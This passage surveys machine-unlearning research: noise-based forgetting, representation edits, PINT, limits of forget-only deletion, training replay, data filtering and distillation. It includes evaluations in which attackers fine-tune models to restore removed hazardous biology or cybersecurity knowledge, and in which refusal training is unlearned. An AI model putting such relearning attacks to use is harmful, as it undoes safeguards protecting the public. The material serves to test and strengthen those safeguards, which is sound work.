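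Setting every weight to zero would meet the definition perfectly but leave the network useless. The method therefore minimises the loss on the retain set plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily remaining information is penalised.

Random noise lowers the divergence by blurring the difference between the two networks. Suppose one weight ends up at $w$ after training with the forget set and at $w'$ after training without it, from the same random start. If both receive bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is at most

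$$\frac{(w-w')^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. With $w = 0.5$ and $w' = 0.3$, a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves at most about 0.7 bits, and a standard deviation of 1 leaves at most 0.03.

Noise also damages retained knowledge. The Fisher information $F$ of a weight, nearly the same measure of sensitivity that TRIAGE uses, predicts by how much. If we compute it on the retain set, the noise raises the loss there by about $F\sigma^2/2$. Minimising this cost plus $\lambda$ times the divergence gives

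$$\sigma = \left(\frac{\lambda\,(w-w')^2}{F}\right)^{1/4}.$$

A weight that matters 16 times as much to the retained data gets half as much noise. Nobody knows $w'$ without retraining, so Golatkar and colleagues assume that the typical gap between $w$ and $w'$ is the same for every weight. They also derived a step that moves $w$ towards $w'$ before adding noise, but their approximations were too crude for it to work in deep networks. Without that step, the noise must be large enough to hide the whole gap, so $w$ and $w'$ have to be close already. That is plausible when the forget set is small and both networks start from the same pretrained weights.

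When the method was used to make an image classifier forget 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, the classifier's error on test images rose from 14.4% to 19.8%. Retraining without the photographs gave an error of 14.6%. The upper bound on the remaining information was about 33,400 nats, or 480 bits per forgotten photograph. One bit is enough to record whether a photograph was in the training data, so a bound this high guarantees very little, although the true amount may be far lower.

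A relearning test gave more encouraging evidence. Networks unlearned with gradient ascent or random labels quickly returned to perfect accuracy when trained again on the forgotten images. The noisy networks took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images. In a follow-up, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2021) report forgetting on large image tasks without losing accuracy.

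### A lossy layer at the end of the network

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, change an image classifier's hidden states rather than its weights. They train a small function $f$ that turns the state $z$ just before the last layer into a new state $z' = f(z)$, which the last layer then classifies instead of $z$. In the standard version, $f$ is a linear map, so each number in $z'$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$.

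With $X_r$ for retained images, $X_f$ for forgotten ones, and $Z$ and $Z'$ for the old and new states, they state their goal as

$$I(Z';Z\mid X_r) = 0, \qquad I(Z';X_f) = 0.$$

They intend the first condition to mean that $f$ loses nothing about retained images, and the second that the new state reveals nothing about forgotten ones. Mutual information is hard to compute for lists of hundreds of numbers, so they replace each term with an upper bound. To get the bounds, they treat each state as if it carried bell-curve noise with a variance of 1. The divergence between two such noisy states is half the squared distance between their centres, so the training loss becomes

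$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert f(z_r)-z_r\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\lVert f(z_f)-z\rVert^2,$$

with $\beta = 0.001$. The first term keeps retained states where they were. The second compares each forgotten state with states from the whole dataset. By the decomposition that helped to explain RMU's collateral damage, its average equals the squared distance to the mean of all states, plus a spread that $f$ can't change. The method therefore pulls forgotten images towards one point, much as RMU does, except that the point is the average state and not a random direction.

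The loss is reasonable, but it doesn't measure information. The image determines $Z$ in an ordinary network, so the first condition holds for any $f$, even one that turns every state into zeros. The bound for the second condition can't fall below half the spread of the states, even if every forgotten image lands exactly on the average and the true information is zero.

The second condition also concerns the current input, so meeting it goes beyond matching a retrained network and doesn't remove anything from the weights.

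The method comes close to retraining when removing whole classes, judged by its outputs. The table shows accuracy on test images. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Forgotten classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one class unlearned | 1.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 0.0% | 94.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original | 64.9% | 59.7% |
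| Tiny ImageNet, ten classes unlearned | 0.6% | 58.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, retrained | 0.0% | 59.7% |

On Tiny ImageNet this was 233 times faster than retraining. A second version needs only the images to be forgotten, because it uses the last layer's weights as stand-ins for the average state of each class. It was 757 times faster than retraining, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 51.6%.

The method did worse when the forget set was a random tenth of the training images. Almudévar and Ortega ran an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 58.0% of the time against the original network, 57.7% after unlearning and 54.2% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose slightly after unlearning, from 70.5% to 70.9%, compared with 68.7% after retraining. Unlearning moved the attack's accuracy more than halfway to the retrained network's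 only on Tiny ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, the attack did about as well as before unlearning, although Almudévar and Ortega describe these results as closely matching retraining.

### CRFU and PINT

*CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the network's own weights, but it works only on a model trained with the information bottleneck objective from the start. The first part of such a model turns an image into the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws a representation from it at random. The second part predicts the label from that representation. Because of this randomness, the amount of information the representation holds about the image can fall.

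CRFU trains both parts on the forget images. It pushes each image's bell curve towards the same standard curve for every input, and it lowers the probability of the correct label. Two further loss terms keep both parts close to their original behaviour.

The method defends against someone who tries to reconstruct a deleted image by comparing the model's outputs before and after the deletion request. In a test with handwritten digits, going from no compression to the strongest setting raised the reconstruction error from 231 to 668 and lowered the model's accuracy from 97.45% to 95.75%. The original training used the same compression setting as the unlearning, so part of this protection existed before any deletion request.

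Shkabrii and colleagues propose PINT, a method that works on ordinary language models. A model can recite a text only if its last hidden state at each position depends on the token that comes next. PINT reduces this dependence for texts in the forget set and keeps the last hidden states for retained texts close to their original values.

To measure dependence, it uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Take $m$ positions in the forget texts, with hidden states $z_i$ and next tokens $x_i$. Let $K_{ij}$ be a similarity score that is 1 when $z_i$ and $z_j$ coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Subtract the averages of row $i$ and column $j$, then add back the overall average, to get $\tilde K_{ij}$. Then

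$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j:\;x_i=x_j}\tilde K_{ij}.$$

HSIC is large when the hidden states that lie close together are mainly those followed by the same token. Suppose "florist" comes next at two positions and "doctor" at two others. If the "florist" states share one spot and the "doctor" states share another far away, HSIC is 0.25. If each spot has one state of each kind, HSIC is zero, because knowing the spot doesn't help predict the next token.

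Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{EM} - \mathrm{EM}_\perp \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}},$$

where EM is the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly, and $\mathrm{EM}_\perp$ is the share it would get right if its predictions had no connection to the text. The factor $C$ measures how intricately the predicted token depends on the hidden state. It could grow while HSIC shrinks, so the theorem offers no guarantee in advance, but in their experiments the growth never cancelled the decrease.

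An injective model gives every distinct prefix its own state. If each prefix in the forget set has only one continuation, the states still determine the next token, and HSIC can't reach zero. But PINT can mix the states so finely that a decoder with limited precision can't separate them. In the terms of the debate on probes, this reduces usable information but not mutual information. PARS has a similar aim but trains against particular probes.

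Pulling every state to a single point would also make HSIC zero, so RMU's collapse is an extreme way of doing what PINT does. In the test with 1,024 invented people, RMU had removed most of the university majors along with the occupations. PINT lowered accuracy on the forgotten occupations almost to chance but kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. On Llama-3-70B, PINT lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% and the general MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

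### Protecting outputs and protecting weights

These methods change different parts of the network and address different attackers.

| Method | Weights it changes | Attacker it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher noise | all of them | has the weights |
| Representation Unlearning | none of the original ones | sees the outputs |
| CRFU | both parts of the network | sees the outputs |
| PINT on TOFU, MUSE and the invented people | all transformer layers | sees outputs or probes hidden states |
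| PINT on WMDP with Zephyr-7B | one matrix in each of three layers | sees outputs or probes hidden states |

Representation Unlearning discards information only after an unchanged network has done its work, so anyone with the files can skip the extra step. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\phi$ for the weights of the added function and $D_f$ for the forget set, then

$$I(\theta,\phi;D_f) \ge I(\theta;D_f).$$

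Publishing both therefore reveals at least as much about the forget set as publishing the original network. Likewise, the toy network with a blanking rule still has row 5 in its table. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the method protects only against attackers who see just the outputs.

A developer could merge the linear map with a linear last layer that follows it, because the two are equivalent to a single linear layer, and so leave no separate part to remove. But this changes only the last layer, like the deliberately superficial method of Jeon and colleagues, and an attacker could probably restore the forgotten classes by training a new one. Almudévar and Ortega suggest using their losses to train the whole network instead, which would change the earlier weights but take much more computing.

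Protecting outputs is still useful if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) treats the information an attacker can get from inputs and outputs as a separate problem. A method that protects only outputs becomes inadequate once someone publishes or steals the weights.

If anyone can download a model, unlearning has to change the weights that hold the knowledge. Changing some weights may not be enough, as the relearning tests on RMU showed. In the WMDP comparison on Zephyr-7B, PINT changed the same three matrices as RMU, about 2% of the model's weights. Shkabrii and colleagues judge forgetting by benchmark scores, memorisation and probes. In one test, probes recovered fewer forgotten TOFU tokens after PINT than after any of the six other methods. This is a good sign, but only retraining would show whether the hazardous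 knowledge comes back.

### When concepts overlap

Forcing a network to discard information usually reduces its accuracy elsewhere. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that part of this loss is unavoidable when the forgotten concept overlaps with others. They study text-to-image generators. A generator may draw a horse when asked for a jockey at a racetrack, so removing horses requires more than blocking the word "horse". But prompts for donkeys produce similar hidden states, so removing horses may also make the generator worse at drawing donkeys.

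They choose one layer and one step of the generation process. The region of a concept consists of the hidden states there for all prompts whose images contain it, widened by a small margin. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that also belongs to other concepts. After unlearning, no prompt may produce the target with probability above $\varepsilon$. The damage $\gamma$ is the average distance that unlearning moves the hidden states for prompts about other concepts. Their theorem is

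$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ is the most that the probability of drawing the target can change when the hidden state moves by one unit.

After unlearning, a prompt that always produced a horse must do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its hidden state must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to donkeys and other concepts, so their states move too. If erasure is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is zero and any overlap makes $\gamma$ positive.

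Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at about 0.174. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each horse state must move by about 5.5 units. With an overlap of 0.81, the average damage from removing horses would then be at least 4.4 units. For castles, whose overlap is 0.27, it would be at least 1.5.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Wang and colleagues checked the limit $L$ by varying prompts in the original model, but the proof uses $L$ to compare the original model with the edited one. An edit to a later layer could remove horses without changing the measured states, and then no finite $L$ would work.

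The overlap is also measured as a share of the horse region, while the damage is averaged over prompts for every other concept, including castles. If only 1% of those prompts fall in the overlap, the argument shows only that the hidden states for that 1% must move, however large $\kappa$ is. The proof therefore needs another assumption to link the two shares. A hidden state can also move without making the picture of a donkey worse.

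The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The last column is relative to the original model.

| Method | Target absent when the prompt names it | Target appears from indirect prompts | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
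| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods removed the target from more than 90% of the images whose prompts named it while preserving more than 80% of related concepts. STEREO did more damage when the overlap was greater, preserving 32% of related concepts after removing castles but only 2% after removing dogs. The trend was much weaker for five other targets, from snakes to cars. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

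All the targets were ordinary objects, so applying the result to biology is an inference. It has some support from language models, where RMU also damaged harmless knowledge of virology and computer security. A future method might still separate harmless from hazardous knowledge better, since PINT separated occupations from majors even though the questions concerned the same people and differed by only a few words.

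However, Shkabrii and colleagues had made occupation and major independent, with 16 people for every combination, so nobody could infer one from the other. Biology is different because knowing how a virus enters human cells helps both someone who designs vaccines and someone who wants a more infectious virus. If a model can work out a hazardous answer from harmless facts that the developer keeps, the developer can only remove the answer by giving up some of those facts or the model's ability to combine them. This limit doesn't depend on $L$ or on how hidden states overlap, and the image experiments can't show how much hazardous biology it applies to.

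## Why deletion can need information that training threw away

Deletion can fail because the network kept too little information. Matching a model trained without certain records may require facts about the remaining records that the original training discarded. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove this in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* for forget-only unlearning, where the procedure receives only the trained model and the records to delete. Plain gradient ascent and NPO without a retain set are both forget-only.

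### Two datasets behind one model

Suppose a learning rule reads whole numbers labelled positive or negative and returns the smallest number labelled positive as a threshold. The model then labels every number at or above the threshold as positive. The threshold is 3 whether the positive examples are 3 and 5 or 3 and 9.

Now someone asks us to delete the 3. Retraining would give 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. But a forget-only procedure receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it must treat them alike. Even if it picks at random, it can't be right more than half the time for both datasets.

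Deleting the 5 from the first dataset is easy, because the model already ignores it and the threshold can stay at 3. Discarding information therefore makes some records trivial to delete, but the records that the model depends on are hard to delete because training has thrown away whatever would replace them.

More practical learning rules have the same problem. A support vector machine separates two classes of points with the boundary that leaves the widest gap. Suppose the boundary must pass through the origin. One dataset has positive points at (1, 0) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (−1, −1). A second has positive points at (1, 0) and (1, −1) and a negative point at (−1, 1). Both datasets give the same vertical boundary. Without the point (1, 0), they give diagonal boundaries at right angles to each other.

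### The impossibility theorem

Radić and colleagues allow the unlearning procedure to be random and only approximately right. They require its output to be within $\varepsilon$ of a comparison output in Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and has an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$. The comparison output is what the procedure produces when given the retrained model and an empty deletion request, so that any noise it adds appears in both outputs.

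A procedure that ignored its input and always returned the same output would meet this requirement perfectly. A second requirement is therefore that an empty request usually leaves the model roughly unchanged. Let $u$ be an upper limit on the chance that an empty request moves the model by more than some distance $r$.

Suppose $K$ datasets all produce the same model, but after the same deletion their retrained models lie more than $2r$ apart. If retraining involves no randomness, then with $\gamma = (\alpha-1)/\alpha$ and natural logarithms, the theorem gives

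$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log K + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u),\;\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{K-1}{K} - \log u\right\}.$$

For the proof, draw a region of radius $r$ around each retrained model. The regions don't overlap. Each comparison output $Q_i$ lands in its own region $B_i$ with probability at least $1-u$. But the unlearning procedure has the same input in all $K$ cases, so it has a single output distribution $T$, which must be close to every $Q_i$. A divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ implies

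$$Q_i(B_i) \le e^{\gamma\varepsilon}\,T(B_i)^{\gamma},$$

so $T$ must give each region a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)^{1/\gamma}$. These $K$ probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which gives the first term. The second term comes from applying the same inequality to the outside of each region, with $T$ and $Q_i$ swapped. At least one region must have $T$-probability $1/K$ or less, so $T$ lands outside it with probability at least $(K-1)/K$, while $Q_i$ does so with probability at most $u$.

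In the threshold example, $K$ is 2. With $\alpha = 2$ and $u = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.2, where 0 would mean a perfect match. With $u = 0.0001$, it must be at least 7.8. The guarantee gets weaker as the procedure becomes more reliable at leaving a model unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

The theorem depends on the learning rule, since a rule that stored its whole dataset inside the model would have no such collisions. Radić and colleagues show that collisions exist for every rule that minimises training errors, provided that a few labelled examples are enough to single out any model in its class. However, their construction deletes more examples than it keeps, which few real requests do. The threshold and the support vector machine are more troubling because deleting a single record is enough to cause the problem.

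### How much the model would have to remember

To support later deletions, the model has to store more about its training data. Radić and colleagues measure this by the mutual information $I(M;S)$ between the model $M$ and the dataset $S$. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $N$ the number of possible values and $m$ the most records that one request may delete, with $n \ge 2m$. For the threshold rule there is a distribution of datasets on which

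$$I(M;S) \ge m\left[\log\frac{N}{n} - \beta\log\left(\frac{N}{n}-1\right) - h(\beta)\right],$$

where $\beta$ limits the chance that unlearning returns the wrong threshold, and $h(\beta)$ is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with that chance. The ordinary threshold contains only $\log(N/n)$.

Suppose there are a million possible values, 1,000 examples and requests for up to ten deletions. The values are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, with one example at a random position in each block. The first nine examples are negative and the rest are positive. The ordinary threshold is the position of the tenth example, which carries about 10 bits of information, the base-two logarithm of the 1,000 possible positions in its block.

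Suppose there are ten possible requests, each removing ten examples. The first removes the leftmost positive example and nine negative ones, the second removes the two leftmost positive examples and eight negative ones, and so on. The correct thresholds afterwards are the positions of the eleventh to the twentieth examples. These are ten independent random numbers of about 10 bits each. Unlearning must be able to recover any of them from the model, so the model must store about 100 bits. If unlearning may be wrong 10% of the time, the minimum falls to 85 bits.

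A simple design that comes close to this bound stores the eleven leftmost positive examples, which takes about 110 bits. It can handle any request to delete up to ten examples, though each deletion may use up one of its ten spares. For requests of up to 500 deletions, the bound rises to nearly 5,000 bits, half of all the information about the examples' positions.

An ordinary trained model can even contain none of the information that deletion needs. Ridge regression is a standard way to fit a line while keeping its coefficients small. Suppose it fits one coefficient to each of several categories, and every example has the label +1 or −1. Each coefficient is then the sum of the category's labels divided by the number of examples plus a constant $\lambda$. If every category has equally many labels of each kind, all the coefficients are zero, however many examples there are. Deleting one positive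 label changes the sum to −1, but the new coefficient depends on how many examples the category had. With $\lambda = 1$, it is −1/2 if the category began with one example of each kind, −1/4 if it began with two and −1/6 if it began with three. Radić and colleagues build datasets of this type in which the fitted model carries no information about the data, but exact deletion of single examples requires about 0.2 bits per training example, or nearly 1,600 bits for 8,000 examples.

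Compression therefore doesn't always make forgetting easier. The information bottleneck would favour the bare threshold, which keeps only what predicts the label, but exact deletion may need some of the discarded information. Reversible layers don't help, because they preserve the current input and the missing facts concern the training data. A model that stores extra facts about its training data to allow later deletion can also leak more in the meantime.

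### Ways round the bound

The memory needed depends on the task as well as the data. In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) consider a system that only has to report whether any threshold fits its data. If examples are only added, two stored points are enough to track every threshold that fits. But if users may later delete any subset, the memory has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

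Changing the learning rule can reduce the memory that deletion needs. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, show that exact deletion for thresholds needs little memory if some threshold fits the data and the designer can choose which fitting threshold to return. They also propose storing the missing information with the people who supplied the data, each of whom receives a small "ticket" and returns it with a deletion request.

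Suppose four people supply the positive examples 3, 5, 9 and 12, paired as (3, 5) and (9, 12). The ticket for 3 records the other member of its pair, 5, and the smallest number in the other pair, 9. If the owner of 3 withdraws, the new threshold is 5, the smaller of the two recorded numbers. If the owner of 5 withdraws too, only the second pair remains and the threshold is 9. With 1,000 people, each ticket holds about ten numbers. Tickets could work for a hospital's patient records, but the people who wrote the web pages in a language model's training data don't have them.

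Another approach is to make the model depend very little on any one record. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes that a differentially private model, whose random output barely changes when one record does, already meets the formal standard for deleting any single record without an update. This requires noise, and to hide whether the threshold should be 3, 5 or 9, the noise has to be larger than the gaps between those values. Adapting the noise to the retained records can reduce it, but then the procedure again needs information about those records.

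Exact deletion can also expose people who didn't request it. Anyone who sees the threshold move from 3 to 5 learns that somebody else's record is a 5. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a certain task, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the retrained outputs. A differentially private algorithm can solve the same task safely once. In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) conclude that matching a retrained model keeps the outputs consistent with the current data, but that privacy needs a separate guarantee.

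### What the theorem leaves open

These results concern matching a retrained model, a stricter goal than removing a capability. If we only want to remove the 3, we don't need to know whether the threshold should become 5 or 9. In the toy network with eight codes, we can remove the code in row 5 by blanking that row, without knowing what the other rows contain. Radić and colleagues say that weaker kinds of forgetting might need far less stored information.

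Some of the difficulty may remain, because a developer also wants to keep harmless abilities, and these can't be fully determined from the model and the forget set. RMU and most uses of NPO therefore add retained text, which takes them outside the forget-only setting. The bounds also come from small learning rules and worst-case datasets. Language models memorise much of their training data, and nobody has shown whether an unlearning procedure could use that memorised data to infer what retraining would have produced.

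### Replaying the training run

A developer who keeps the training data can avoid the problem by retraining. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to do this that reproduces a chosen set of target weights bit for bit.

During the original training run, the software logs which examples go into each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's state. To delete some records, the developer loads the last checkpoint from before any of them appeared and reruns training from there. The software replaces each deleted record with a dummy example that has zero weight in the loss. The other examples, the seeds and the learning rates stay the same.

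Maclaurin and colleagues could run training backwards only by storing the digits that rounding would have destroyed. Replaying training forwards doesn't require those digits, as long as the rounding happens the same way each time.

Abdullah X tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B by deleting a random 5% of the 20,256 records in a training run. The replay used a copy of the data without those records, while the target came from a separate run that kept the full data but gave those records zero weight. All 2,775,208,960 of the model's parameters matched the target, as did the optimiser's state. The two runs shared most of their code, so a mistake in it could have affected both equally.

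The log took up only 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint, but the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. If $m$ deleted records appear at random points in a run, they divide it into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length, and the replay has to cover all but the first. It therefore repeats about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of the run, or half for one record and 95% for twenty. Replay saves a substantial amount of work only when the deleted records all appeared late. In a test on a smaller model, one such request required repeating 41% of the steps.

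The method also requires the developer to have set up the logging before training, and to still have the retained data and a checkpoint that the deleted records never influenced. The software and hardware must match the original. Abdullah X demonstrated exact replay only on single graphics processors, whereas large models train on thousands. The Pythia experiment covered only some extra training of a finished model. Replay would preserve anything the model had learned before then, because it was already in the starting checkpoint.

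Matching the target weights exactly doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. In another test, Abdullah X trained a version of Llama with about a billion weights on the 4,000 TOFU questions, then replayed the run without 400 of them. The model's scores on those 400 questions barely changed. It may never have learned the answers, since the training was gentle and there were no earlier scores to compare against. A replay can also leave a capability intact because other records teach it.

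### When the order of training matters

Retraining on the same retained records can produce different weights. In tests on a Pythia model with 160 million weights, Abdullah X also regrouped the retained records into full batches, leaving no gaps where records had been deleted. The resulting weights differed from the replay's every time. The formal definition of unlearning allows for such differences by comparing probability distributions, but it still assumes a fixed training procedure.

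Language models are trained in stages, and Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of those stages affects what unlearning does. They study "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Their theorem covers linear regression models with more weights than they need. If two such models learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent on the same forget set makes their predictions diverge exponentially.

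Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the forget set contains one example with input 1 and target 0, so the loss is $w^2$. A step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1+2\eta)w$, which multiplies the gap between any two such models by $1+2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the gap grows 117-fold in 50 steps. If both models are supposed to match the same retrained model, at least one will not.

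Gradient ascent eventually ruins a model, so the model's behaviour in the first few steps matters more. Yu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's fictional authors, mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then used gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified NPO to make the models unlearn the refusals. Removing the refusal stage leaves the same three stages in the same order, so one model retrained on those stages would be the right target for all four versions.

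The four versions diverged within a few steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, NPO lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 3.4 when the model had been trained on refusals third, but by only 0.7 when it had been trained on them last. Forgetting was weakest for the most recently learned material in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. Yu and colleagues didn't train the reference model, so they can't say which version came closest to it.

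They conclude that no method can match retraining for every model if it uses only forget-set gradients and ignores the training history. This doesn't rule out methods that use retained data, such as RMU, or that prepare for deletion during training, such as replay.

The training history also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. In two of the orders, the other unsafe wording also became unlikely. In the remaining four, the model lost only the targeted wording and could still give the same unsafe answer using the other.

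## Models that never held the hazardous knowledge

A model has no hazardous knowledge to unlearn if its developer kept hazardous text out of the training data. Such a model is close to the reference model that studies of WMDP had mostly lacked. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained and released several such models for *Deep Ignorance*.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues used an existing language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Software then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checking. A small classifier checked the rest and rejected those it classified as being about hazardous biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

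They also tried rejecting every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This "strong filter" removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part, which used more instructive and specialised text. The "weak filter" used the classifier in the final part only, and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw a little of their text twice.

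Always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test that compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer without showing it the other options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that turns the hidden states of hazardous text at right angles to their old direction. Filtering did not visibly reduce performance in reading, common sense or general knowledge outside biology.

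They then trained the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models protected by circuit breaking. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also undid circuit breaking quickly, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

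The attack's 305 million tokens are a small amount of text, about 0.06% of what the models trained on, and the attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training text, since even WMDP was expensive to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

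### Why estimates of resistance differ

Later studies are less favourable to filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, a model treated with RMU needed about two thirds as much text to reach that level as one trained on filtered documents. Filtering's advantage over RMU was therefore much smaller than its tenfold advantage over circuit breaking.

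Filtering single tokens worked better than filtering whole documents. A web page about greenhouse farming may mention salmonella in one sentence, and Rathi and Radford cut out the medical words and kept the rest. Models trained this way needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up under attack. Before any attack, the largest one predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computing. With document filtering, the equivalent model used about 30 times less. Both factors grew with model size.

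Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that filtering alone is very quick to undo on this kind of measure. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text, and a model with a billion weights still caught up after 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. They then added one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training, which raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training presumably repaired most of the damage, and predictions of general text hardly worsened. On medical exam questions, though, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

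These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the attacks also had different goals. The unfiltered models had learned medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model could probably close some of the gap by learning how medical papers are written, whereas answering WMDP questions requires specific facts.

A deeper problem with using relearning speed as a sign of ignorance is that a model with no information about the hazardous material may still learn it very quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that has a single weight $a$. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the output is $ax$, and the correct answer is $x$. When $a = 0$, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is $(a-1)^2/2$, which has gradient −1 at that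 point, so one gradient step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1 and the model is right every time. The attacker supplied the missing information, but the model was already built to use it.

A network can also retain information that doesn't speed up relearning. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and moves to 0.1 or −0.1 to record the yes-or-no answer to a hazardous question. The network then trains on 100 harmless examples, each of which multiplies the weight by 0.9. The weight's sign still records the answer, but the weight is so close to zero that relearning the answer takes practically as long as learning it for the first time.

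Rosati and colleagues also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Over a few hundred updates, the filtered model's advantage depended on how they set up the attack. Under one set-up, which left the model's initial answers unchanged, the filtered model learned the attack questions about as well as the unfiltered model, though it still did somewhat worse on questions held back from training. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their results put the size of the effect in doubt, but their runs were much shorter than the original 10,000 steps, so a longer test could still find one.

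### Copying behaviour into new weights

Filtering requires a developer to sort the whole training set and then train from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from an already trained model. In their first experiment, they trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English model's output probabilities, on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. A model can therefore behave like one that was never trained on Korean and still retain knowledge that helps it relearn the language.

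Distillation, the training of one model to imitate another's outputs, acts as a bottleneck between two sets of weights. Take the toy network that keeps code 5 in its table behind a blanking rule, and train a fresh network on its answers. The fresh network learns seven codes and a blank. Code 5 never appears in an answer, so it can't get across. More generally, let $D_f$ be the forget set, $\theta_s$ the new model's weights after training, and $O$ everything it trains on, meaning the texts and the old model's outputs for them. If the new model starts from independent random weights, the data processing inequality gives

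$$I(\theta_s; D_f) \le I(O; D_f).$$

Lee and colleagues used three methods, including RMU, to make a model unlearn Korean, then distilled each unlearned model into a new network. They did the same for multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. The distilled networks relearned the removed skills more slowly than the unlearned models did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

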